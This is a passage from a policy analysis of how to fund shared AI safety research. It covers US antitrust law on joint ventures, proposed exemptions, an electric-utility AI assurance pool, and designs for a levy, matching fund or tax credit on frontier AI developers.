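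Joint research has had special treatment under U.S. antitrust law since the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard* (2024) requires courts to judge whether a joint research venture is reasonable, rather than treat it as illegal per se. The current version of the law, the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019), covers ventures for theoretical analysis, experiments and the testing of basic engineering techniques. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop standards in 2004.

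The law also reduces the damages a research venture can owe in an antitrust case. Someone who wins such a case can normally collect three times the damage they suffered, but according to The IT Law Wiki, research ventures owe only the actual damage, plus interest and legal costs. To get this protection, the companies have to notify the federal government of the venture.

A safety laboratory that several developers funded under a written contract would fit this law well. A fund that makes grants to universities should raise even fewer problems, because the companies don't have to discuss prices, products or release dates. Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for why the AI Safety Fund has raised only about $10 million. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work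 than the public debate suggests.

The law is less clear about informal cooperation. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model may want to call the rival the same day. Such a call involves no contract or formal venture, so the notification process will seldom help, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion, but an answer often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

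Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had as a result been cautious even in discussing how to recognise distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. They had not discussed how to stop it. The Just Security article is by people who helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting the law as a serious obstacle. The article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from working together.

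Agreements on prices or release dates carry the greatest antitrust risk. If developers agreed to pause work whenever a model failed a safety test, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead thinks the companies would have a somewhat better argument if an independent auditor ran the tests by fixed rules. He also warns that a promise not to undercut one another, so that everyone could afford safety research, could count as price fixing. Developers would run a similar risk if they imitated GRI by agreeing to add the same research surcharge to their prices, but not if a law required the charge.

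Advice from federal agencies can't fully reassure a company's lawyers, because customers and state governments can sue as well. In September 2026 a private suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). These are allegations, and they concern the pace of development, not joint research.

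### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information and assistance on serious AI risks, such as weapons development, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the bill would cover much pooled research. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first. Capitol Releases quotes a Google executive who welcomed the bill's "clear rules of the road".

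To qualify for this protection, a company would have to prove that it acted for a security purpose and that no more than an insubstantial part of the activity served any other purpose. A joint project on a technique such as human feedback that made models both safer and more attractive to customers might fail that test. The companies could still rely on the 1984 act if they set the project up formally.

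Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

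The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on the same question. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept out competitors. Another cited a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers and doubted that a court could excuse harm to competition because of a benefit unrelated to competition. A court set a similar limit on FERC in 1991, when it refused to count cleaner air as a benefit to gas customers. The Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the experts' doubts may not apply to joint research.

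The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body is modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The 2004 amendment could protect the body while it writes standards, but not necessarily its member companies. Shared standards could make research results more useful, but the research would still need funding.

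### A pool for the users of AI

EPRI has started its own pool, and most of its members use AI rather than develop it. On August 6, 2026, it announced SAFERai.power, a project to help electric utilities decide whether an AI system is safe enough for a particular job. The American Public Power Association names 28 founding members. Most are utilities, but the list also includes Microsoft, Nvidia, two regional grid operators and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. It does not include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

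The fees are modest. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page sets them at $15,000, $25,000 or $40,000 a year, depending on the member's size, for two years. If all 28 members paid the top fee, the project would collect:

28 × $40,000 × 2 years = $2.24 million

It would collect $840,000 if every member paid the lowest fee. Each member also contributes about 80 hours of its experts' time, which adds up to a little more than one year of full-time work across all members. Small members get the same access as large ones, as they did in EPRI's early days. Utilities can pay the fee from the supplemental project account included in their EPRI membership.

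The members will produce a common method for rating risks, standard forms for recording evidence and a software toolkit. Under the method, the supplier has to show what its product can do and how it has tested it. The utility has to show that its own use of the product is safe, which includes explaining what the system may change without approval, how staff supervise it and what happens when it fails. The method assesses the product and its use separately because a model that gives good advice to an engineer might be dangerous if it could operate switches itself.

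EPRI aims to release the full toolkit as open-source software in 2028, so a utility that pays nothing now can use it then. Founding members get earlier access and help design it. This is a compromise between EPRI's original policy of open results and its later practice of withholding them from companies that didn't pay. It may be enough to persuade utilities to pay $40,000 a year, especially since most lose nothing when a utility in another region uses AI more safely. Many can also ask their regulators to let customers cover the cost.

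The project can make AI safer to use in a power system, but it won't do much to explain why a model misbehaves or how to train a better one. Research on those questions usually requires access to the model's inner workings, which the developers control. But utilities can refuse to buy a system if its supplier doesn't provide the evidence they ask for. If enough of them used the same forms, suppliers would have a commercial reason to do more of the testing themselves.

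## Designing a levy on frontier AI developers

The two voluntary funds for outside AI safety research have raised about $46 million in three years. A levy of 0.3% on the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would bring in that much in about two months. But the levy has to be hard to avoid, and it has to fund research beyond what companies already do.

### Three legal forms

A government could regulate frontier developers as utilities. A commission would approve their prices, which would include a charge for shared research, much as approved rates did for EPRI and GRI in their early years. Developers could count on recovering the full cost only if their customers had to pay the approved price. Gas pipelines also had approved rates, but still had to offer discounts when customers could buy elsewhere.

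AI developers have few captive customers, since many businesses can switch to another company's model with modest changes to their software. A commission could make approved prices hold only by restricting switching or keeping out new developers, which could easily cost customers more than the research was worth. It would also have to work out the cost of products that developers replace every few months. Price regulation might make sense if one developer came to dominate the market, but it would be an expensive way to fund research.

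A statutory levy would let developers keep setting their own prices but require each of them to pay, as the American propane charge does. That charge is collected when companies add odorant or import the fuel, steps they cannot easily avoid. But an AI developer can serve American customers from a data centre abroad, and anyone can download an openly released model and run it privately without paying its developer.

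The remaining option is voluntary dues under the threat of a tax, as at EPRI's founding. Suppose a levy would cost a developer $100 million a year and its voluntary dues would be $25 million. The developer would save money on average by paying the dues if refusing would raise the chance of the levy by more than 25 percentage points. In an industry with only a few large developers, each might well believe its refusal would have that much effect. The threat of a tax is also more believable than most threats of AI regulation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a larger majority.

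Once the threat fades, each developer would have a reason to leave, because developers would not have the cost recovery that probably kept EPRI's members paying. A statutory levy therefore suits competing developers best, provided that the quantity it is charged on is hard to move or hide.

### Choosing the base

| Base | How easy it is to measure | Main ways to escape | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
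| Revenue from AI | Company accounts show it, but AI can be hard to separate from other products | Bundle AI with other products, or record the sales elsewhere | Mostly customers, if nearly all sellers pay |
| Computing used for training | Developers and cloud companies keep records | Train abroad, or stay just below a threshold | Mostly developers |
| Computing capacity | Officials can count chips or meter data centres | Build data centres abroad | Anyone who uses the computing, including for purposes other than AI |
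| Units of model output | Developers count them for billing, but outsiders struggle to check the count | Run an openly released model privately | Mostly customers, if nearly all sellers pay |

Revenue is the simplest base for a levy on a company that sells little except AI. It is harder to apply to a company like Google, which also uses AI in products that carry advertising. Faivre and Cen discuss two partial solutions: requiring companies to put their AI business in a separate subsidiary, and treating a product as AI if the company markets it as AI. The second would at least discourage companies from exaggerating the role of AI in their products.

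The levy could also apply to sales to customers in the country, wherever the developer's servers are, so that moving a data centre abroad would not reduce it. Several European countries taxed digital companies in this way. The United States threatened them with tariffs because many of the companies were American (Irwin, Wu and Barez, *Position*, 2026). An American levy would be less likely to cause such a dispute, since many of the leading developers are based in the United States.

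Like a flat fee, a charge on training doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so companies would pay it mainly out of profit or by cutting other spending. It might also discourage the largest and perhaps most dangerous training runs. But companies would have a reason to train abroad or just below any threshold, and Faivre and Cen warn that technical thresholds go out of date quickly.

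The advantage of a charge on computing capacity is that companies running openly released models privately would also have to pay, because they still need chips. But if the charge applied only to purchases from cloud providers, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, and if it applied to every large data centre, it would include those used for weather forecasting and film animation.

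Economists have criticized taxes on computing more than any other kind of tax considered here. According to ICLE, the research centre where he is chief economist, Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that computing is an intermediate good, something firms use to make other things, so taxing it pushes them to use less even where it is the cheapest way to do a job. He also thinks the tax base is too narrow and too mobile to raise much. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, adds that such a tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. Both were arguing against taxes meant to deal with job losses from AI, which would need much higher rates than a research levy. A charge of 0.3% would do far less damage, but their objections are still a good reason to prefer a levy on revenue.

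Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers already bill many customers by the token. However, a company can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, and some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees, so an auditor who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot yet check the count reliably. For now, they say, auditors would need access to the model's inner workings. They suggest charging a standard amount for each type of model when the count is in doubt, but admit that nobody has worked out how to set that amount.

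Irwin and colleagues propose taxing a percentage of what customers pay for tokens. They argue that tokens are a more stable base than computing. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a tax on computing falls by half, but the number of tokens stays the same. This would keep a fixed charge per token stable, but a percentage tax would still fall by half if the developer passed its saving on by halving the price. A percentage tax on tokens amounts to a revenue tax that leaves out subscriptions and anything else developers don't bill by the token. Their version would also leave out sales to other businesses, because it would tax only final consumers. A levy on all AI revenue would be broader and easier to audit.

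### What 0.3% of revenue would raise

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. American utilities spent an average of 0.3% of revenue on research in 1994. At the same rate, the two developers would pay:

$100 billion × 0.003 = $300 million a year

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would pay 6 cents more each month if the company passed on the whole charge. That is 72 cents a year, the same as a household would have paid under the gas research charge that FERC rejected in 2004.

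The rate is only a historical benchmark. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a much larger figure based on what people would pay to avoid a small chance of dying. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income each year is justified. For the United States, that is roughly a thousand times the $300 million. But his figure covers every way of reducing the risk, not just research, and it depends on how dangerous AI is and whether spending helps. In an earlier draft, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was nothing.

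Whether the levy raises the full $300 million depends partly on which other sellers have to pay it. Suppose exempt suppliers offer an equally good model, and 30% of the two developers' revenue comes from customers who would leave over any price increase, while the rest would stay. The two developers can either absorb the charge for the customers who would leave or raise prices for everyone.

| Who has to pay, and how the two developers respond | Levy receipts | Paid by customers | Paid by the two developers | Sales lost |
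|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers pay, and the two raise all prices | $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Very few |
| Only the two pay, and they absorb the charge for customers who would leave | $300 million | $210 million | $90 million | Very few |
| Only the two pay, and they raise all prices | $210 million | $210 million | Nothing | $30 billion |

The developers would rather give up $90 million than lose $30 billion in sales, so the levy would still raise about $300 million. But nearly a third would come from their profits, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against it. They couldn't withdraw from a levy required by law, the way pipelines could withdraw from GRI, but they could ask Congress to repeal it.

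Few customers would switch models to avoid a 0.3% levy. A business with a monthly bill of $1,000 would save $3, much less than the cost of testing another model. At 10%, the rate Irwin and colleagues use as an example, it would save $100 a month, and switching would be more attractive. This is a good argument for charging as many sellers as possible a low rate.

Customers may also move to exempt suppliers for other reasons, for instance because openly released models improve. If 30% of the revenue moved, the rate needed to raise the same amount would be:

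0.3% ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.43%

That is still low enough to be harmless. If 90% moved, the rate would have to be 3%, and the levy could start to drive away the remaining customers.

Exempting small companies would reduce the levy's revenue only slightly. If each developer paid only on revenue above $500 million a year, OpenAI and Anthropic together would still owe $297 million. Because the levy would apply only to revenue above that threshold, a company that exceeded it by a dollar would not owe $1.5 million.

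### Fees in New York and proposals in Congress

New York will begin charging frontier developers on January 1, 2027. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The charge applies only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, these developers must pay pro rata shares "to defray the operating expenses" of administering the Act.

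The money will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will receive reports of serious safety incidents and check that developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The charge covers only the office's costs, so it can't pay for research unless the legislature changes the law.

New York's Act shows how a state can make a levy hard to avoid. A large developer, wherever it has its headquarters, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. According to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can recover unpaid charges and impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on companies that fail to file. DWT also warns that the Act could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which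 wants to override state laws on AI development. A federal levy would not face that risk.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would each create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Even if developers had to pay for this work through fees like New York's, the money would go to supervision, and shared research would still need separate funding.

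Other proposals would raise money from AI companies for different purposes. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that considers data centres' energy use, and Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres consume. Safety research would have to compete with these causes, which all have more obvious beneficiaries.

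Faivre and Cen list paying for oversight as one of the three main reasons to tax AI. They cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for its centre that tests AI models. A $300 million levy could multiply that centre's budget many times over, but this would leave much less for research. Legislators would have to set the split between supervision and research in law, because a regulator with urgent work to do could easily spend everything on supervision.

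### Matching what developers choose to fund

A levy could also encourage developers to contribute more of their own money. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the danger, as estimated in a survey of experts. The proceeds would then top up developers' own contributions to safety research through quadratic financing, a method devised by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl. If n companies contribute c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on to a project, the project receives:

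total = (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … + √c<sub>n</sub>)²

The fund pays the difference between this total and what the companies gave. The formula favours projects with many supporters.

| Contributions to one project | Companies give | Fund adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company gives $5 million | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| One gives $4 million and two give $1 million each | $6 million | $10 million | $16 million |
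| Five give $1 million each | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |

The square roots discourage free riding. When five companies contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $5 to the project, so that company will keep giving until another dollar of research is worth only 20 cents to it. That dollar is then worth 20 cents to each of the five, or $1 in all, which is what it costs. Companies acting only in their own interest therefore fund the amount of research that is best for the group.

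This works less well if the companies compete. Suppose each company loses 10 cents for every dollar of research because its rivals benefit too. It will then stop giving when a dollar of research is worth 30 cents to it, and the project will be too small. The formula also leaves out the public, because only developers contribute. Trout's insurance fee is meant to correct that. Research that makes AI safer should lower the fee, so developers would have a reason to value that research.

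That depends on getting the fee right. The government once charged nuclear plants for a similar guarantee based on their power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plants more carefully. Trout would instead base the fee on experts' estimates of the risk, and pay experts more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, this rewards experts for answering honestly as long as most of the others do. But it can't correct a mistake that most experts share, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare their answers with.

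Quadratic financing is also easy to cheat. If a company splits $5 million into 25 payments of $200,000 and makes them through affiliates that look independent, the project receives:

(25 × √0.2)² = $125 million

The fund would have to treat affiliated companies as one contributor. It would be harder to stop five developers from agreeing to support each other's favourite projects. Trout would punish such agreements with heavy fines. Since the industry is so small, a simpler rule might be safer. The fund could pay $2 for every $1 from developers, but only for projects that at least three of them support and independent reviewers approve.

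### Tax credits and computing power

A tax credit would reduce a company's tax bill when it funds safety research. In the model of research funding, a credit has the same effect as recovering part of the cost from customers. Suppose a dollar of open research is worth 30 cents to each of five developers, or $1.50 in all, and none of them loses anything when its rivals benefit. With a 50% credit, a developer would still spend 50 cents to gain 30, so none of them would fund the research. The credit would have to exceed 70%. A credit that large would also go to research that developers would have done anyway because it improves their products.

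A credit for in-house research would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. A credit for payments to an independent research fund would be easier to check. For example, a developer that owed $150 million could direct up to a fifth of it, or $30 million, to projects the fund had approved. The fund would spend the rest on its own priorities.

Faivre and Cen also discuss charging companies less if their models do well on public safety tests, which would reward results instead of spending. But they warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer, so the tests would need frequent changes.

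For some research, access to computing power matters more than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable models, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. The developer can give safety research more computing power without delaying new models by using less to serve customers. Taking it from capability research instead would delay those models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

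In Gan's main example, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. If most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These numbers depend on assumptions about the danger and about how quickly safety research reduces it, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is the comparison between taking computing from customers and taking it from capability research. Gan finds that customers lose less when the computing comes from their own services if finishing the capability research would free a lot of computing for them, because they would then lose a great deal from any delay. Otherwise, capability research should contribute as well. According to one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its computing costs were for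 uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, customers in the model lose less if the computing comes from capability research.

The same choice arises with a levy paid in money. A charge on revenue falls largely on customers, while a charge on training falls more on capability research. Gan's result therefore somewhat supports a training charge, although revenue is easier to measure and harder to move.

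A law could also require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders can measure a company's total computing fairly well, and cloud providers can tell training from serving customers, but safety research is harder to identify. A requirement to give outside researchers a fixed amount of computing time would be easier to check. If developers could count that time towards the levy, the law should value it at its cost to them, not the price they charge customers.

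### Control, access and publication

Developers' engineers know which problems appear in the newest models, so a fund would need their advice. But if developers controlled the fund, they could favour research that improves their products and avoid research that might lead to stricter rules. Faivre and Cen warn that developers could also weaken the levy by lobbying for exemptions and credits, because AI companies are rich and well organised while the people who would benefit from the levy are scattered. A sensible compromise would give developers some of the board seats but no vote on projects that examine their own models. Most of the board should be independent scientists and representatives of the public, and the reviewers who rank proposals should have no financial ties to developers.

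A levy would fund research, but it would not by itself give researchers access to developers' models. With black-box access, a researcher can only send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also shows what happens inside the model, which researchers need to find out why it misbehaves. Developers have good reason to be careful with white-box access, because it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. A law could require developers to let approved researchers work on the company's own computers, under its security rules, and let the fund appeal to a regulator if a company refused. Without such a requirement, the fund could still pay for theory, outside testing and work on openly released models, but it might miss problems in the most capable models.

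The fund should normally publish its results, except for details that would help attackers. New York's RAISE Act lets developers remove passages from the safety documents they must publish, to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A research fund could adopt the same rule, but the fund would decide what to remove. Unlike EPRI's nuclear safety centre, the fund should also have to report serious dangers directly to the government.

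Legislators also need to protect the money. Faivre and Cen note that tax revenue can be spent on other things unless the law reserves it for its intended purpose. Even then, Congress could cut the $55 million it gives NIST for AI research and use the levy to replace it, so total spending would rise by less than $300 million. A ban on advertising and lobbying would prevent a repeat of the propane council's campaigns. Because of the gas rulings, the law should also say that benefits to the public count.

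### Would companies cut their own safety research?

Developers could respond to a levy by doing less for AI safety themselves. They would probably stop giving to the existing voluntary funds, but those funds have raised only about $15 million a year, so the loss would be at most about 5% of a $300 million levy.

A larger concern is that developers might cut their own safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that they spend $1 billion a year on it, and outsiders could do $200 million of that work equally well. If the companies cut half of that $200 million, total safety research would rise by $200 million instead of $300 million. Developers would have little reason to cut research that improves their products or that regulators require. Work they do mainly for their reputation is more at risk, since a company could point to its levy payments instead. Faivre and Cen raise a similar worry,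 that a company may treat an AI tax as the price of carrying on as before.

The levy could also affect safety by making AI more expensive to develop. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied competing developers that divide their computing between safety and performance. When computing becomes dearer, they buy less for both purposes. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but weaker models are easier to make safe. With identical developers, the price rise makes a disaster less likely only if:

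θ > α / β

Here α measures how much safety improves with more computing for safety, β measures how much performance improves with more computing for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer halves both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

0.5<sup>0.5 − 0.5θ</sup>

The odds improve by about 19% if θ is 1.5 and get about 16% worse if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the true value. A levy of 0.3% would change the amount of computing very little, so its effect would be small either way, but a heavy tax on computing could do real harm if θ is low. Exempting computing that developers use for safety would reduce this danger, but it would also give them another reason to relabel their work as safety research.

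The law could forbid developers to reduce their own safety spending, but they could evade that by relabelling too. It would be more effective for the fund to choose research that companies rarely do, such as work on how several AI systems interact. FERC applied a similar rule to Texas Eastern's coal-seam project in 1980. Some of the fund's results might even lead companies to do more safety work, because a new test that reveals a fault puts pressure on them to fix it. Legislators should also require developers to report their safety spending, using a fixed definition, for at least a year before the levy starts, so that any later fall can be detected.
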